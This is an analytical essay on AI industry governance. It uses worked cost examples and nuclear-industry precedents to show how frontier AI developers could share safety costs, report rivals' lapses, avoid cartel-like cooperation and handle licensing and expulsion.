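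### When a company invests and when it speaks up

Companies that share a reputation may still skip precautions that would benefit the group, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a precaution costs one company $10 million and, by making a damaging accident less likely, saves the group $60 million, shared equally among its members. Ignoring private benefits such as fewer lawsuits, the company gets back $15 million in a group of 4, so it invests. In a group of 12 it gets back only $5 million, so it doesn't invest, although the group would have gained $50 million overall. A penalty of more than $5 million for skipping the precaution would change its decision.

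No one can penalize a lapse until someone discovers it, and rivals may be the first to hear of it, perhaps from an engineer who changes jobs. Suppose a company learns that a rival has skipped a required security test. If it exposes the rival, it loses $4 million for certain, because customers begin to doubt every licensed developer. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $30 million. That is an average loss of $3 million, so the company stays silent. If the chance of an accident were 20%, the average loss would be $6 million and the company would expose the rival.

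The company breaks even on speaking up when the lapse has about a 13% chance of causing an accident, and few single lapses are that dangerous. If the chance is 1%, the company would speak up only if the accident would cost it more than $400 million. If several companies know about the lapse, each may also wait for another to speak up and take the $4 million loss.

Confidential reporting makes a firm more willing to report a rival. If the company could tell an inspector privately at a cost of $1 million, it would report the rival even when the chance of an accident was only 10%. INPO's confidential grades similarly let executives criticize a plant without alarming the public about every reactor. But outsiders can't tell which plants are badly run, so they can't pressure the owners.

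A shared loss is only one of five conditions that help competitors cooperate, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). Companies are more likely to cooperate on developing AI responsibly if they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little when others don't reciprocate, gain little by cheating, and all lose heavily if nobody cooperates. A shared reputation mainly provides the last of these, so a developer that tests a model for three extra months can still lose customers to one that doesn't. Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, acknowledge that this problem shrinks if being first to market turns out to be worth little.

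### Making rivals share the cost

Legislators could make each company's losses depend more directly on how its rivals behave. Under Dean Ball's plan, for instance, if the government disqualifies a certifier, all of its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer therefore has a reason to choose a strict certifier, and to object if the certifier is lenient with another client.

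However, a developer that proves its certifier is lenient may lose its own protection from lawsuits. It would do better to switch certifiers without reporting the problem, leaving careless developers with the lenient one. Ball's rule would work better if a developer that reported a problem could keep its protection while it looked for a new certifier. The government may also hesitate to disqualify a certifier that had approved most of the leading developers, because doing so would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

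In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman models this on the state funds that use money from surviving insurers to pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

In the earlier invented example, a $3 billion precaution made a $1 trillion accident one percentage point less likely each year. It saved the responsible company only $1 billion, because the company could lose no more than $100 billion. Suppose 11 rivals had to cover the other $900 billion equally. The precaution would then save each of them about $0.8 billion a year, or $9 billion in total. No single rival would save enough to justify paying the remaining $2 billion, but three together would. They could also make the precaution a condition of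 sharing their safety research. The example assumes that each rival could pay $82 billion after an accident, which many couldn't.

Friedman would set each company's share according to its riskiness, estimated from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures mostly measure how big a developer is, so a large, careful developer would owe more than a small, careless one and couldn't reduce its share by hiring better security staff. Inspection grades like INPO's would be a better guide, if anyone could produce them for AI.

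A developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer pay everything it can before its rivals owe anything. But bankrupting it could hand its staff and technology to a less careful owner, so Friedman also considers having rivals pay sooner, perhaps as a loan that the developer must repay. He adds that rivals who feared such recklessness would watch one another more closely. They would need to see enough of one another's work to notice it.

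Shared liability also requires a court to find somebody liable. Reddy points out that this is harder for AI than for a reactor accident, because several steps may separate a model's answer from, say, a biological attack. Rivals that expected to share the cost would also have a reason to help the developer fight the case.

In the American nuclear industry, after a major accident at any reactor, the owners of all the others must contribute to the compensation. Reddy thinks this arrangement helped bring INPO about, but offers no evidence. Congress introduced these payments in 1975, but the industry founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Shared liability alone evidently wasn't enough to make the companies inspect one another.

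### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

AI developers have already formed groups of their own. One is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). It funds independent safety research and in March 2025 announced an information-sharing agreement, though few details of how it works are public. When the Forum started in 2023, it required applicants to be developing frontier models and to show a strong commitment to safety, which a company could do without being inspected.

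The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to inspection because it relies partly on outside auditors, but each company chooses its own auditors, and no agency supervises the process. The table compares both arrangements with the two older programs.

| | Entry requirement | Inspection | What happens to a member that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Running a nuclear plant; NEIL insures only members | Teams that include experts from other companies, about every two years | Pressure from other executives, higher insurance costs, possible NRC action |
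| Responsible Care, before certification | Membership of the trade association | Companies assessed themselves | No explicit penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developing frontier models and showing a commitment to safety | No inspection program announced | No expulsion procedure announced |
| White House accord | A signature | Outside auditors chosen by each company | No penalty in the accord |

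In December 2026, both AI arrangements look more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. The accord could still improve if the auditors' reports reached someone who could act on them, such as an insurer or a regulator.

Developers have begun to examine one another's models. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for unsafe behavior. The most consequential example so far is the Amazon report that preceded the government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5. Other developers may now hesitate to let a rival look for weaknesses in their models.

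### Keeping problems quiet

A group may protect its reputation by hiding problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor, and embarrassing information about both companies began to emerge. According to a 1983 opinion article that Trout cites, the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear companies that wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The industry was already building INPO at the time, so firms can inspect one another and still conceal problems.

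Employees may also stay silent. In a survey on the Deepwater Horizon and three other rigs shortly before the 2010 disaster, 46% of crew members felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. An AI engineer could have similar fears, especially if the few companies that might hire her next all belong to the same group.

The best reply is to make sure someone outside the group gets the information. At Peach Bottom, contractors could turn to the NRC when the owner ignored them. The duty in the three state AI laws to report critical safety incidents serves the same purpose. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help with dangers that haven't yet become incidents. None of this requires publishing every near miss, and a regulator could keep minor reports confidential if it released totals for each company.

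### Cooperation that resembles a cartel

Competitors that meet to discuss safety could also agree to limit competition. Suppose three developers find that their new models fail a safety test and agree to delay releasing them for six months. The delay may prevent an accident, but it also lets all three keep selling their old models without competing against better ones. Customers couldn't easily tell whether the companies had agreed for safety or for profit.

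Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to delays that raise their profits, but it may also discourage them from agreeing to delays for safety. Felstead argues that the possibility of an investigation can deter useful cooperation even when it is legal. Federal antitrust agencies published guidelines in 2000 that recognized the benefits of some joint work between competitors, but withdrew them in 2024. Anthropic asked for new guidance on safety coordination the same year. Felstead favors either such guidance or a law modeled on existing rules for sharing information and joint research.

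Friedman thinks courts would probably uphold genuine safety agreements, because judges can weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, but favors an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Legislators could keep the exemption narrow. It might cover a delay tied to a published test, provided a government official attends the meeting, and exclude any agreement on prices or customers. Developers outside the group should be able to see and challenge the test, since members could otherwise choose one that only they had prepared for.

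### A licensor that doesn't want to expel anyone

Suppose a developer passes its licensing examination in January and an inspector finds serious security failures in March. If the licensor revokes the license, people will ask why it approved the company two months earlier, and may doubt its other approvals. If the developer instead quietly promised to fix the problem, everyone would avoid the embarrassment. The other license holders might also prefer this, because they could lose customers in a scandal.

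Having few members makes expulsion harder. If hospitals and banks depend on a developer's models, shutting it down could do immediate damage, so the licensor may keep giving it another chance. A voluntary group can expel a developer but can't stop it from operating, and the group then loses access to the company that most needs inspecting.

Regulators can act more easily when they have penalties short of expulsion. The NRC kept Peach Bottom closed for about two years, then let the company run it again after the company changed its management. An AI licensor could likewise suspend one model, stop a developer from starting larger training runs, or demand a new head of security. It could also make some suspensions automatic, such as when a developer misses an inspection, so that no official has to decide whether to embarrass the agency. Separating the officials who approve companies from those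 who discipline them would also help, because officials could then punish a company without admitting that they were wrong to approve it.

Expelling a company can also reassure the public about those that remain. California might have found it harder to justify letting Waymo expand if it had tolerated Cruise's conduct. A licensor could build this trust by publishing every suspension from the start, including short ones for minor failures, so that the first serious case doesn't look like proof that the system has failed.
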